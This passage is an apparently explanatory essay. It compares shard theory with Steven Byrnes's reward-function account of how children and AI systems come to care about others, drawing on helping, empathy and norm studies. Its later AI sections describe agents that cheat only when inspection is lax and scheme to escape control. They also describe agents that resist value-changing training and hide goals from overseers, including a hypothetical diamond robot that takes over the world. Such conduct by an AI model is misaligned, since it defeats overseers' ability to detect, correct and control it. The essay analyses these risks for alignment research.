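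| After she helps unseen | Starting strengths (C and S) | What happens on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 and 1 | Concern keeps its 90% share |
| The effort costs her something, taking 0.5 off C | 9 and 1 | The wish to look helpful catches up after about 450 occasions |
| Her brother's relief rewards her, adding 1 to C | 1 and 9 | Concern catches up after about 220 occasions |

In the first row, praise can't change the balance because it follows both motives equally often. If C had started at zero, it would have stayed there. So praise from onlookers can strengthen concern that already exists, but in this model it can't create any. In the third row, concern overtakes a motive that started much stronger because concern leads to a reward that the other motive doesn't.

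Both accounts include a possible source of that extra reward. For Pope and Turner, it could be her brother's smile, which Maya sees even if their father is out of the room. For Byrnes, it would be Sympathy Reward, which she could get even when she never sees her brother's reaction.

They also differ about where C comes from. According to shard theory, Maya might first attend to her brother's distress for reasons that have little to do with him. Crying is loud and unpleasant, and an upset brother is no fun to play with. Rewards would then strengthen her thoughts about how he is feeling, and those thoughts could start to affect her decisions even when the noise doesn't bother her. That last step relies on Turner's argument that learned values need not be about the reward that produced them. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit makes her brother's distress unpleasant to her from early on. But the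 same circuit makes her father's admiration rewarding, so in Byrnes's account too she starts with both motives, and their balance could differ from child to child.

A reader of the September essay suggested a reason why people don't all learn merely to look kind. Human beings have always lived among judges about as clever as they are, and people of bad character often give themselves away even when they know someone is testing them. If faking kindness usually fails, the easiest way to seem kind is to be kind, so onlookers' rewards would favour genuine concern. This is plausible but hard to check, because people who fake kindness successfully go unnoticed.

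### Toddlers who help without a reward

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed in 2006 that 18-month-old children help strangers without being offered a reward or praise. They tested 24 children on ten small problems, such as a man reaching in vain for a clothes peg he had dropped. All but two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds. The children seldom handed things back when he had thrown them down on purpose, so they were responding to what he seemed to want and not just returning objects.

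By 18 months, though, children have been rewarded many times for helping at home. Audun Dahl observed families there and reported in 2015 that parents and siblings often encouraged, thanked and praised infants who helped. So the children in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment helped without a reward that day, but they may have been rewarded for helping before.

In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello tested how a material reward affects this early helping. An adult kept dropping things in front of 20-month-olds who had toys to play with, so helping meant leaving the toys. Some children received a small cube each time they helped, which they could drop into a box to make it jingle. Others received praise, and the rest got no response. In a second phase, with no cubes or praise for anyone, the children who had earned cubes helped a little over half the time, compared with more than 80% in each of the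 other groups. Each group had only about a dozen children.

Ordinary reinforcement doesn't explain this. Under the temporal-difference rule, a child who stops getting cubes should gradually lose the extra interest in helping that the cubes produced, but her interest shouldn't fall below that of children who never got any. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that the children had been helping for its own sake and that rewarding them weakened this motive. In shard theory's terms, the cubes may have strengthened thoughts about getting cubes, which then displaced thoughts about the adult's problem. Or the children may simply have been disappointed or annoyed when the cubes stopped.

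Katharina Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello addressed this possibility in 2016 with 96 three-year-olds who could give up some of their own share to make a division equal. Children who had earlier received a material reward for sharing equally later shared less than those who had received praise or nothing. The researchers checked whether the children were paying their partner back for ending the rewards, but this didn't explain the result. The study extends the earlier finding to a different behaviour rather than replicating it exactly. A 1989 experiment by Richard Fabes and colleagues found a similar effect in schoolchildren, but mainly in those whose mothers approved of using rewards. The harm may therefore depend on how a child interprets the reward.

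Praise can do more for younger children. Dahl and colleagues gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of the infants. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the rest, and they still helped more on several later occasions without encouragement. Encouragement made no difference to the older infants. This is good evidence that social reward can help start helping behavior or speed up its development, as shard theory would predict. It doesn't show whether the infants cared, since a 14-month-old may pass things to adults because it is a pleasant game.

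A better clue to the motive comes from a 2012 study in which Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils. Pupils widen with arousal, and the children's stayed wide while an adult needed something and nobody fetched it. They narrowed about equally whether the child fetched it or another adult did. If the children had mainly wanted praise or the fun of helping, someone else's help should have disappointed them. They don't seem to have needed the credit, though they may only have disliked seeing a task left unfinished.

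Concern for reputation is easier to find in older children. In a 2012 experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching. In later work by Warneken and Tomasello, two-year-olds helped about as readily whether or not a parent was in the room. If this order is right, concern for others usually develops before the wish to look helpful, so C begins larger than S in the model above. But the order doesn't show why, because by the age of two both smiles and an innate circuit would have had time to produce that concern.

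### Infants' preference for helpers

An even earlier sign of moral feeling now looks doubtful. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden figure with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up the hill and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that moral judgment begins before parents could have taught it.

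ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, repeated the hill experiment with 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and could use data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the main condition, 49.3% chose the helper, about what chance would give. The infants watched the climb on video rather than live, which may have affected the result, and other experiments have used different scenes. Still, the hill result is no longer good evidence of an innate liking for helpers. This does little to weaken Byrnes's account, because his proposed circuit responds to how people seem to feel and doesn't require infants to judge how a stranger treats somebody else. Even a reliable preference for helpers wouldn't have proved much about care, since an infant could prefer them simply because they are useful to have around.

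### Adults who could walk away

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether adults who feel empathy help for the other person's sake or to relieve their own discomfort. In a 1981 experiment, he and his colleagues had 44 women watch another student, Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks but was actually an actor on videotape. Each woman could offer to take Elaine's place. The researchers varied how easy it was to stop watching, and raised or lowered empathy by describing Elaine's interests as similar to or different from the viewer's.

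| | Could leave soon | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% offered | 64% offered |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% offered | 82% offered |

Women who felt little empathy mostly left when leaving was easy, as people would if they wanted only to stop feeling bad. Women who felt more empathy offered to help even when they could easily leave. Each group had only 11 women, so the 18% of low-empathy women who helped when they could easily leave were just two people, but Batson's group found the same pattern in several later experiments.

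Leaving the room doesn't remove the memory of Elaine, so the women may have offered to help to avoid feeling guilty that evening. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by telling some participants that a procedure would make them forget what they had heard about a person in need. Those who felt empathy still offered to help. Robert Cialdini had objected in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. In his experiments, people helped less when they believed a pill would keep their mood from changing for a while. He and Batson continued to disagree about what this showed.

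Jim Fultz, Batson and others reported in 1986 that people who felt empathy for a lonely student offered her their time even when nobody else would know whether they had. The woman at the station was in a similar situation. These results make it hard to maintain that adults help only to be seen or to escape their own distress. But they are weak evidence about how concern for others forms, because a woman whose concern grew from thousands of rewarded smiles and a woman with Byrnes's circuit would both offer to take Elaine's place.

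Batson also found people who wanted to look fair without being fair. In a 1997 study, students had to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task could earn raffle tickets and the other was dull. The students were given a coin and told that most people thought flipping it was the fairest way to decide. Ten of 20 students flipped it in private, and nine of those ten then took the better task. Fair flips would give the better task to at least nine of ten students only about 1% of the time, so some of them must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. Nobody else saw the coin land, so perhaps they wanted to look fair partly to themselves. Byrnes's Approval Reward could produce this behaviour because it responds to imagined observers, but a habit formed over years of being watched by real people could produce it too.

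### Norms that people learn and enforce

Some researchers explain much of human cooperation by learned norms. FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, argue that reciprocity sustains the norms of fairness, altruism, trust and cooperation. People return good for good and harm for harm, and they probably learn how to behave from the rewards and punishments that result. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. People routinely reject unfair offers. Third parties will also pay to punish an unfair division that didn't affect them, and one proposed reason is that people can be punished for failing to punish.

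In the Dictator Game, the first player gives away about 28% of the money on average, even though the second player cannot refuse the split. FeldmanHall and colleagues connect such generosity to indirect reciprocity, in which a kind act brings some later benefit from the community. This explains how generosity benefits the giver, but not what the giver wants. Parents also benefit when their children look after them in old age, but few people conclude that parents love their children for that reason.

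In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes used a version of the game that tests people's motives for giving more directly. After deciding how to divide $10, players could instead take $9 and leave, and the other person would never hear that there had been a game. Someone who only wanted money should have kept the $10, and someone who cared about the other person should have stayed and shared. Yet 11 of 40 players left. In a second experiment, the other person would never learn where any money had come from, and only one of 24 players left. Much of the giving in such games therefore seems to come from not wanting to disappoint someone who expects something. Averages like 28% therefore overstate how much people care about strangers, at least in a laboratory.

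Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) that people learn the mental abilities specialised for handling norms, as well as the norms themselves. The usual evolutionary view is that people inherit these abilities genetically, including a motive to follow and enforce rules. Heyes divides normative behaviour into complying with norms, enforcing them and talking about them. She attributes part of this behaviour to inherited processes that aren't specific to norms and that many other animals share, such as learning from reward. She attributes the rest to explicit reasoning about what people may or must do, which children develop through conversation and other dealings with adults.

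In a well-known argument, Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats, because most people do badly on a logic puzzle about cards with numbers and colours but well on a puzzle of the same form about whether drinkers are over 18. Byrnes suspects that the second puzzle is easier because people already know the rule and why it exists. He predicted that they would do equally well with a rule against touching a hot stove, which involves no cheating. Someone then gave the card and stove puzzles to an early language model, which failed the card version ten times out of ten and solved the stove version nine times out of ten. This shows that learning from text can produce the same kind of gap, though it doesn't show how people solve the puzzles. Byrnes remains open to the idea that people have some adaptation for detecting cheats.

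Heyes has made a similar case about empathy, which matters more for the dispute over care. In a 2018 article, *Empathy is not in our genes*, she proposes that babies learn to feel what others show. When a baby is upset, her mother often responds with a sad face, and when something frightening happens, both are frightened at once. The baby therefore learns to associate other people's expressions with her own feelings. If Heyes is right, the woman at the station could find a lost boy's distress unpleasant without having a circuit built for that purpose.

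Other people are often upset when the baby isn't, which should weaken the baby's association between their distress and its own, unless learning switches off at those moments, as Byrnes proposes. Heyes can answer that social life keeps renewing the association, because families go on sharing good and bad news. On her account, empathy should weaken in people who stop sharing emotional events with others, while on Byrnes's, it should mostly persist.

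Learned norms best explain behaviour that is close to manners, such as tipping a waiter in a town one will never revisit. They are less convincing as a complete account of care. Someone who feels nothing for a lost child can still follow a norm of helping, but would presumably stop once the norm was satisfied, for example after telling a guard. The woman who misses her train to wait with the boy does more than most people would demand of her.

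Byrnes also doubts that the benefits of a good reputation would be enough by themselves, because people aren't strategic enough to be kind exactly when it benefits them. Many people who can't feel pain, for example, are careless about injuries even though they know the damage will matter later. Byrnes thinks evolution likewise had to make approval rewarding in itself, because people wouldn't reliably work out that they need it. The comparison supports an innate wish for approval better than it supports innate sympathy, since sympathy often has no later benefit for people to overlook.

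### What parents can reward

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has described how punishment might lead to ethics. A child steals, her parents punish her, and she learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". He suggests that sociopaths learn only the second, while in most people the first grows into a real sense of right and wrong. In the same dialogue, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to treating people as blank learners shaped entirely by rewards. He said that the Soviet Union had tried to raise a new kind of person on that theory and failed.

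Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky's objection runs together two claims. One is that people learn from reward during their lives, which he accepts. The other is that parents or governments decide what is rewarding, which he calls preposterous. The difference is easy to see if we write the reward as

r = R(s)

where s is everything about the child and her surroundings at that moment, including what she is thinking. Parents can change s by offering a sweet, a hug or a telling-off. But R, the child's reward function, belongs to the child, and it determines what those things do to her. Forbidding a book can make it more attractive, which is why reverse psychology sometimes works.

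This limits how far "simply choose to reinforce cooperative behavior" can apply to people. Parents choose which acts to praise, but they can't choose how rewarding the praise is, and they usually can't see which motive they are praising. (The designers of an AI do write its reward function, but they usually can't see which motive they are rewarding either.) Parents can influence the motive somewhat by changing what a child is thinking about. Maya's father could say "look how happy he is now" instead of "good girl". In both accounts, that should direct more of the reward to thoughts about her brother. Martin Hoffman found that parents who pointed out how a child's behaviour affected other people tended to have more considerate children than parents who relied on threats. As with praise and callousness, the influence may also run the other way, because considerate children may be easier to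 reason with.

### Care from reward alone

Showing that reward alone had produced genuine care would require a learner that starts without any innate reward for other people's happiness or relief and earns simple rewards only for outward acts of helping. Afterwards, it would have to keep helping when it expected no reward, audience or return favour. It should also help in ways that had never earned anything, and hold back if its usual help would make the other person worse off, because otherwise a strong habit could be mistaken for care.

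An experiment by Justin Aronfreed and Vivian Paskal in the 1960s comes closer than most to testing whether reward can produce care for others. Girls aged six to eight played with a box that had two levers. One lever sometimes delivered a sweet, and the other sometimes turned on a red light. When the light came on, the experimenter showed obvious delight and hugged some girls. Others got only the hug or saw only the delight. In the test, the experimenter still looked delighted at the light but no longer hugged anyone. Most of the girls who had experienced both together chose the light more often than the sweets, and the other girls generally didn't. The first group had come to value another person's pleasure enough to give up sweets for it, apparently because it had earlier been paired with a hug.

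The result supports Pope and Turner's claim that a simple reward can make someone else's happiness attractive. But the girls were at least six and had presumably cared about people for years. The experimenter sat in front of them, so they may have wanted her approval, and the test was too short to show whether the preference lasted. They were also learning from hugs, which are rewarding partly because they come from people.

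Researchers can control past experience more closely in rats. Russell Church reported in 1959 that rats pressed a lever for food less often when another rat nearby was receiving shocks. The effect was larger in rats that had earlier received shocks at the same time as a neighbour. The shared shocks had made the neighbour's pain more disturbing to them, but they may only have learned that squeals mean a shock is coming, in which case they were afraid for themselves rather than caring about the neighbour.

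Researchers could tell these apart by letting such rats hear squeals in safety until the squeals no longer frightened them, then testing whether the rats would still work to stop a neighbour's shocks. If they did so more than rats without the paired history, simple punishment would have left them with something more like concern. Even then, the training may only have strengthened social instincts the rats already had. No experiment on people or animals has ruled this out, because every subject has its species' innate rewards.

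## What each account predicts for training AI values

Unlike a person or an animal, an AI has only the rewards its programmers give it, so both accounts should make clearer predictions about AI than about people. The podcast AXRP described shard theory as a view of alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Byrnes also reasons from people to machines, but mostly about future AI that learns and chooses the way the brain does.

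### Predictions that could fail

Shard theory, as Udell describes it, tries to link the rewards a learner gets, and when it gets them, to the values it ends up with. Applied to AI, the theory makes these predictions:

- An agent comes to value what it was attending to when the reward arrived. If two robots get the same rewards for the same movements, but one was thinking about diamonds and the other about shiny things, they should end up wanting different things. The prediction fails if both end up wanting whatever the reward measured.
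- Early rewards have the most influence. The same rewards in a different order should therefore produce different values, and the difference should last.
- An agent forms several values, each active in some situations. An agent that pursued a single goal everywhere would count against this.
- Formed values resist change. Once an agent can foresee that training will remove something it wants, it should try to avoid that training.
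- Rough rewards can be good enough. A trainer who sometimes rewards the wrong thing should get a weaker version of the intended value, and not a completely different one.

Byrnes's account leads to a different list:

- The reward function largely determines what a capable agent wants. Agents with the same reward function should become alike after long enough in the same surroundings, even if their early training differed.
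- Kindness doesn't appear unless the reward function contains something suited to producing it. An agent that had learned only from rewards for finished tasks, and still made sacrifices for people when it had nothing to gain, would refute this.
- Behaviorist rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour and its effects, produce agents that want to cheat when they can get away with it. The prediction fails if a capable agent with such rewards passes up a chance to cheat that it knows is safe.

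Some of these predictions are compatible. Turner accepts that different rewards produce different values, and Byrnes accepts that an agent may protect what it already wants, as people do when they avoid addictive drugs. The two accounts conflict most clearly over early training. In *Two paths forward* (revised in 2026), a chapter of his series, Byrnes suggests that designers of an AI that keeps learning should start by mostly ignoring its "childhood", because the AI will spend most of its life in the real world, which they can't control, and will settle into whatever its reward function favours there.

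Byrnes adds exceptions that bring him closer to Turner. An AI may take irreversible actions long before the world has time to reshape it, and it can edit its own code more easily than people can edit their brains. So an AI could keep its early values if it locks them in soon enough, even if Byrnes is right about how learning works.

Shard theory's claim about attention also implies that reward itself should seldom become an agent's main goal. In 2025, Turner weakened this prediction for language models, which have read about reward before anyone rewards them. *Physics of RL* also gives reason to doubt it. In its mathematical toy model, more varied training makes an agent more likely to reason about how to get reward, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting chance of such reasoning. This may be because a trick for solving mazes earns reward only in mazes, while working out what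 earns reward helps in every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motives resembling reward-seeking have started to appear.

### Cheating that nobody detects

Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do great harm. Such a reward function can penalize only detected lies, so it effectively penalizes getting caught rather than lying itself.

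Suppose an agent earns 1 when honest work succeeds, which happens with probability 0.6, and 0 when it fails. Cheating earns 1 if nobody notices and −1 if somebody does. (These numbers are invented.) If q is the chance of getting caught, the average rewards are

honest work: 0.6

cheating: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Cheating pays better whenever 1 − 2q is more than 0.6, which means whenever q is below 0.2.

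Inspectors who catch more than 20% of cheating may still not be good enough, because the agent may learn to tell when they are paying attention. Suppose half its tasks get a lax inspection that catches 5% of cheating, and the other half get a strict one that catches 55%. Inspectors would catch 30% of the cheating if the agent always cheated, but only 5% if it cheated only on tasks with lax inspections.

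| Policy | Lax inspection | Strict inspection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Always cheat | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.40 |
| Cheat only when inspection is lax | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

A heavier penalty helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty for getting caught is 9, cheating is worthwhile only when q is below 0.04, so it is no longer worthwhile on the lax tasks. But an agent that became careful enough to be caught only 3% of the time would still average 0.7 by cheating.

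Byrnes doubts that agents will prefer a simple rule, such as "never cheat", to a complicated one, because he thinks learners easily pick up exceptions when the exceptions are rewarded. If a game-playing program can learn to avoid Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue, a more capable agent can learn to follow rules except when nobody will notice.

The policy that earns the most reward in these calculations isn't necessarily the one an agent will learn. A shard theorist would reply that rewards can strengthen only what the agent does. If an agent starts out cheating once in a million tasks and trains on 10,000 tasks, it has about a 1% chance of ever cheating during training. In the other 99% of cases, it never finds out that cheating earns more reward, and training keeps strengthening whatever led to honest work. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best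 possible policy.

Byrnes answers that capable agents explore in small ways and then plan. An agent doing complicated work will sometimes leave out a minor awkward detail, and sometimes it will benefit from doing so. Over time it may come to like the general idea of getting away with things. It can then be attracted to a much more serious plan without ever having tried anything like it. Byrnes compares this to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and decides he would like to go to outer space. It would be very hard to stop the child from wanting this, even though he can't get there.

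This is a good reason not to rely on an agent's lack of practice at cheating, but it doesn't fully answer the shard theorist, because it assumes that the small successes strengthen a liking for getting away with things. An agent that left out a detail because it thought the reader would be bored might only learn to write shorter reports. What the agent learns depends on what it was thinking, which we can't tell from the reward alone.

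The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection. Training rewards an agent for what it did over some limited period, so it should encourage power-seeking only if gaining power increases the agent's reward within that period. Byrnes replied that people can plan much further ahead than the periods over which they have been rewarded, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Shah also pointed out that AI monitors can be imperfect as long as the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes rewrote part of the essay in response, but he still thinks imperfect monitors would leave the agent wanting to cheat, even if they kept it from succeeding.

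Programmers could also set honeypots, traps in which an AI seems to have a safe chance to misbehave and gets a penalty if it does. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doesn't think they would remove the wish to cheat. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times learns which escapes fail, but he still wants to escape and would go if a riot left the gates open. However, the prisoner strongly wanted freedom before he ever tried to escape. A honeypot early in an AI's training might stop a comparable wish from forming, and shard theory expects timing to make this kind of difference.

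Byrnes's claim would be hard to refute by watching an AI behave well, because it is about what the AI would do if it were sure it could get away with behaving badly. He counts an AI as scheming even if it never finds an opportunity and so cooperates forever. A test would have to convince the AI that nobody was watching, or find its motives inside the network.

### A robot that wants diamonds

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is a detailed story about how trainers might give an AI a chosen value and make it last. He picked diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. He says he made up many of the details, and that he didn't think this was the likeliest way for people to build general AI. The story goes like this:

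1. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data, which gives it a concept of diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
2. Trainers reward the robot for going near diamonds. This strengthens something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".
3. Trainers swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the robot for approaching. The robot doesn't yet know that anyone is training it, so it can't be avoiding the chairs merely to protect some other goal.
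4. The tasks get harder and include chess games and real mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. Trainers also reward the robot for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds to a certain two, so that it doesn't settle for a few.
5. The robot works out how training changes it. It foresees that if it lost interest in diamonds there would be fewer diamonds, so it avoids changes that would have that effect.
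6. By now it also values power and games and, more weakly, reward and human approval. These values reach a bargain, which Turner calls a values handshake, and the robot settles on stable preferences in which diamonds play the largest part.

In Turner's scenario, the AI takes over the world and kills everyone before its values settle into this compromise. Turner counts this as a success because the exercise is only about whether trainers can choose a value for the AI.

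Step 3 is meant to address the problem that a learner could come to value any of several things that accompany reward. But step 4 doesn't separate diamonds from reward itself, since both come at the end of every task. Turner expects the robot to care about diamonds before it understands its training, and to develop only a weak interest in reward afterwards. The toy model in *Physics of RL* makes that less certain, because training becomes most varied in step 4.

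Turner isn't much worried about trainers' mistakes. If a trainer accidentally rewards the robot for turning round near a wall, this weakly strengthens a habit of turning round near walls. He expects the robot's interest in diamonds to weaken as mistakes increase, and to do so smoothly except perhaps when the interest is very weak. Trainers also wouldn't need an exact definition of a diamond, since some people love diamonds without their brains ever having had such a definition.

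This seems right for occasional random mistakes, but consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If a good glass copy always fools the trainers, they reward the robot every time it approaches one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe another consistent mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*: reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a hospital might want healthy patients but reward an AI for every test it orders. According to shard theory, the AI could then come to value testing.

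A reader also questioned how much early training matters in very large networks. Each update changes a larger network less, and training might strengthen every pattern in a large network that fits the rewards, including ones that started late. The reader was unsure, partly because larger networks usually get more training data, which could cancel the effect.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the whole plan a few days later in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He argued that a robot rewarded only for finding diamonds would never learn to think. If it had to think to succeed, its rewards would also strengthen goals related to understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner answered that his harder tasks do require thought, and agreed that the robot would also develop other values.

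Soares also expected the robot to come to want things such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why it would want these instead of diamonds, rather than wanting both. He conceded that an interest in diamonds might fail to form properly, and called this one of the main ways the story could go wrong.

The most serious disagreement was about step 6. Soares thinks that when a clever agent reflects on its conflicting values, the result depends heavily on how it resolves the conflicts. Many people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, yet could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person might decide to care about distant people too, or that nearby people matter less than they had thought. The strongest feeling doesn't always prevail. Someone may love mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and end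 up giving the unease more weight.

Turner replied that a robot with a strong interest in diamonds would reject any bargain it expected to produce no diamonds. He thinks the pleasure of mocking rivals loses to other strong values, such as kindness, because it conflicts with them directly, whereas the robot's interest in diamonds competes with its other goals only for resources. But he called Soares's worry "live and legit".

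Another participant pointed to a gap in Turner's reply. The values that survive reflection may be the ones most closely tied to planning, such as a wish for knowledge or power. An interest in diamonds might be more like an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight, which the planning part of the mind could treat as a nuisance. Someone else suggested rewarding the robot for reflecting and concluding that it wants diamonds, since reflection is a situation like any other. This follows from shard theory, but by then the robot may understand its training well enough to say what the trainers want to hear.

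Participants also argued about what human reproduction suggests. One said that people have many separate drives connected with having children, and that most people still have children even though they are clever enough to avoid it. Another pointed out that birth rates tend to be lower among richer and better-educated people, who can satisfy some of those drives with contraception, pets and other spending. Human behavior therefore gives some support to Soares's prediction that side goals take over, though in most cases those goals haven't replaced having children altogether.

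Byrnes's account also suggests that a robot's interest in diamonds would fade if it kept learning outside the laboratory, because it would find diamonds there without getting any reward for them. Turner needs step 5 to happen before that interest fades.

### Controlled goals or human-like instincts

In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two ways to make brain-like AI safe. On the "controlled AGI" path, designers choose a particular motive, such as inventing a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and try to build an AI that has it. Turner's diamond plan also aims for a chosen motive. On the "social-instinct AGI" path, designers work out the innate circuits behind human kindness, improve them if they can, and build something like them into the AI. They wouldn't need to know exactly what the AI will want, because their confidence would come from understanding how such instincts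 lead to values.

Byrnes recommends working both on giving AI social instincts and on building controlled AI, whose designers choose its task. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, because some people are kind, while nature contains no example of a controlled AI. Designers could also combine the two approaches, for example by giving a controlled AI some social instincts as a safeguard.

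Designers couldn't assume that an AI with social instincts copied from humans would behave like a decent person. It wouldn't have a human body or childhood, it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person, and researchers would probably copy the circuits imperfectly. Byrnes suggests hoping for something like the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. To predict how the AI would behave, designers would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine, and Byrnes says nobody has written it yet.

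He also rejects the idea that raising an AI in a loving family would be enough. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and it sometimes ends in terrible injuries. He thinks a loving family probably would work for an AI that already had human social instincts, although it might not be necessary. Even then, companies might face pressure to replace generous AIs with ruthless ones that compete better.

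Both paths depend on the reward function, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) Byrnes complains that hardly anyone studies what it should contain. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on maximizing it. In the 2026 revision of his series, he added reward function design to his recommended research programmes, rating it four stars out of five, or five for work aimed specifically at alignment. The few existing ideas include rewards for curiosity and methods for inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, and he would like dozens more.

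Researchers have managed without such a field because they can train an agent, see what it does, switch it off and adjust the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent is good enough at planning to see the adjustment as an obstacle. It could then hide what it wants to avoid the adjustment. Until then, products would keep improving, so commercial success wouldn't show that the problem was solved.

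Byrnes and Turner differ in practice mainly in how much they emphasize reward functions. Turner's plan uses what he calls "extremely boring" rewards and focuses on what the robot learns first, which objects the trainers swap and when the robot starts to understand itself. Researchers should study training schedules if Turner is right, but on Byrnes's account a good schedule can't make up for a reward function that gives the AI no reason to care about anyone.

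### Giving an AI Sympathy or Approval Reward

Byrnes argues that a reward can produce something like human compassion only if it responds to what the AI is thinking. He illustrates this in *Reward Function Design* (2025) with an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers him a series of deals. On the first day, pressing a button would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from getting HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea, and he refuses even though nobody would ever know.

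An AI in a laboratory might get a similar series of chances to break rules unnoticed, and Byrnes expects it to commit worse and worse violations because each earlier one was rewarded. He thinks he differs from the AI because the thought of suffering aliens is immediately unpleasant to him, while the AI's reward function penalizes a violation only if someone catches it. A shard theorist could explain his refusal differently. Pressing the button on the first day may have strengthened his willingness to prevent disease without making harm to aliens more attractive.

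To build Sympathy Reward, programmers would need a way to detect real people in the AI's input and a learned predictor that could find ideas like "she is in pain" in the AI's thoughts. The predictor would have to learn only while people were present, so that its response to distant people didn't fade. Programmers would also need a substitute for the bodily feelings from which people learn what pain and pleasure are. Byrnes has said, in a discussion of intelligence, that they could simulate hormones or even a whole body if these turned out to matter.

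Approval Reward would need the same parts, plus a way to respond most strongly when a person is paying attention to the AI. That response would then have to extend to people the AI only imagines. A programmer can't get this effect by secretly pressing a reward button whenever the AI follows a rule. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), the AI would just learn to want someone to notice it following rules.

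Byrnes has warned that an AI with only Sympathy Reward might impose pleasure on people who don't want it. Its detector could also make mistakes, such as treating dolls as people or failing to recognise people the AI had only read about. Because the predictor stops learning when nobody is around, such mistakes could last, and an AI's early encounters with people might matter a great deal. Byrnes's proposal would therefore produce the kind of lasting early influence that shard theory predicts.

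Approval Reward could make an AI more willing to accept correction, since someone who cares what others think will usually stop helping people who object. But it also makes people seek status and avoid blame, and an AI that wanted to impress someone might decide to deceive them. Much would depend on whom the AI admired. If it cared mostly about the opinion of other AIs or a cruel group of people, it could take pride in following their norms.

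Byrnes also thinks Approval Reward explains why people often welcome changes in their own values. People admire open-mindedness, so they like to see themselves as open to change, whereas an agent without Approval Reward should try to keep its current desires. If he is right, shard theory's prediction that formed values resist change may fit many AIs better than it fits people, and an AI with Approval Reward could change a lot, for better or worse, when it reflected on itself.

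A reader pointed out that an AI might learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity the reward function detects, just as it might learn to fool an inspector. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks curiosity rewards, which depend on what the learner knows and not just on its behaviour, make alignment harder. He also admits he hasn't yet explained in enough detail why human social rewards should escape the problem.

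Byrnes doesn't expect AI that learns mainly from rewards to have Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately include it, and he says nobody knows how to do that yet. Language models, by contrast, often act as if they had it because they learn by imitating people, most of whom do have it. He says he can't tell whether they will still act this way as they become more capable. He isn't satisfied with shard theory's explanation of why people aren't ruthless.

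### Whether AI is easy to control

Pope and Nora Belrose were much more optimistic in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that most children grow up reasonably kind even though parents can influence a child's brain only from the outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. In their view, AI developers should be able to do better because they can read and adjust every connection in a network.

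In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes replied that this gives parents too much credit. He thinks that, except in cases of severe neglect or harm, children become kind mainly because evolution gave them drives that lead to kindness. He finds it almost as odd to say that parents shape children into kind adults as to say that parents give them four-chambered hearts. Pope and Belrose also stressed that these drives are fairly simple. Byrnes agreed, but didn't see how a simple solution helps people who haven't found it.

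He thinks training from human feedback doesn't supply the missing drives because it captures adults' preferences. An adult's sense of humour, for example, is very different from the innate reaction that produces laughter. He accepts that this training might capture adults' preferences quite well.

Byrnes also thought Pope and Belrose's essay considered only language models. They argued that an AI couldn't keep a secret plan to kill people, because training would take apart the circuits behind the plan and reuse them for something more productive. Byrnes pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Pope and Belrose also argued that developers can reset an AI's memory and repeat an experiment exactly. Byrnes objected that an AI that learned continuously would change slightly even after reading a newspaper, so earlier results might no longer apply.

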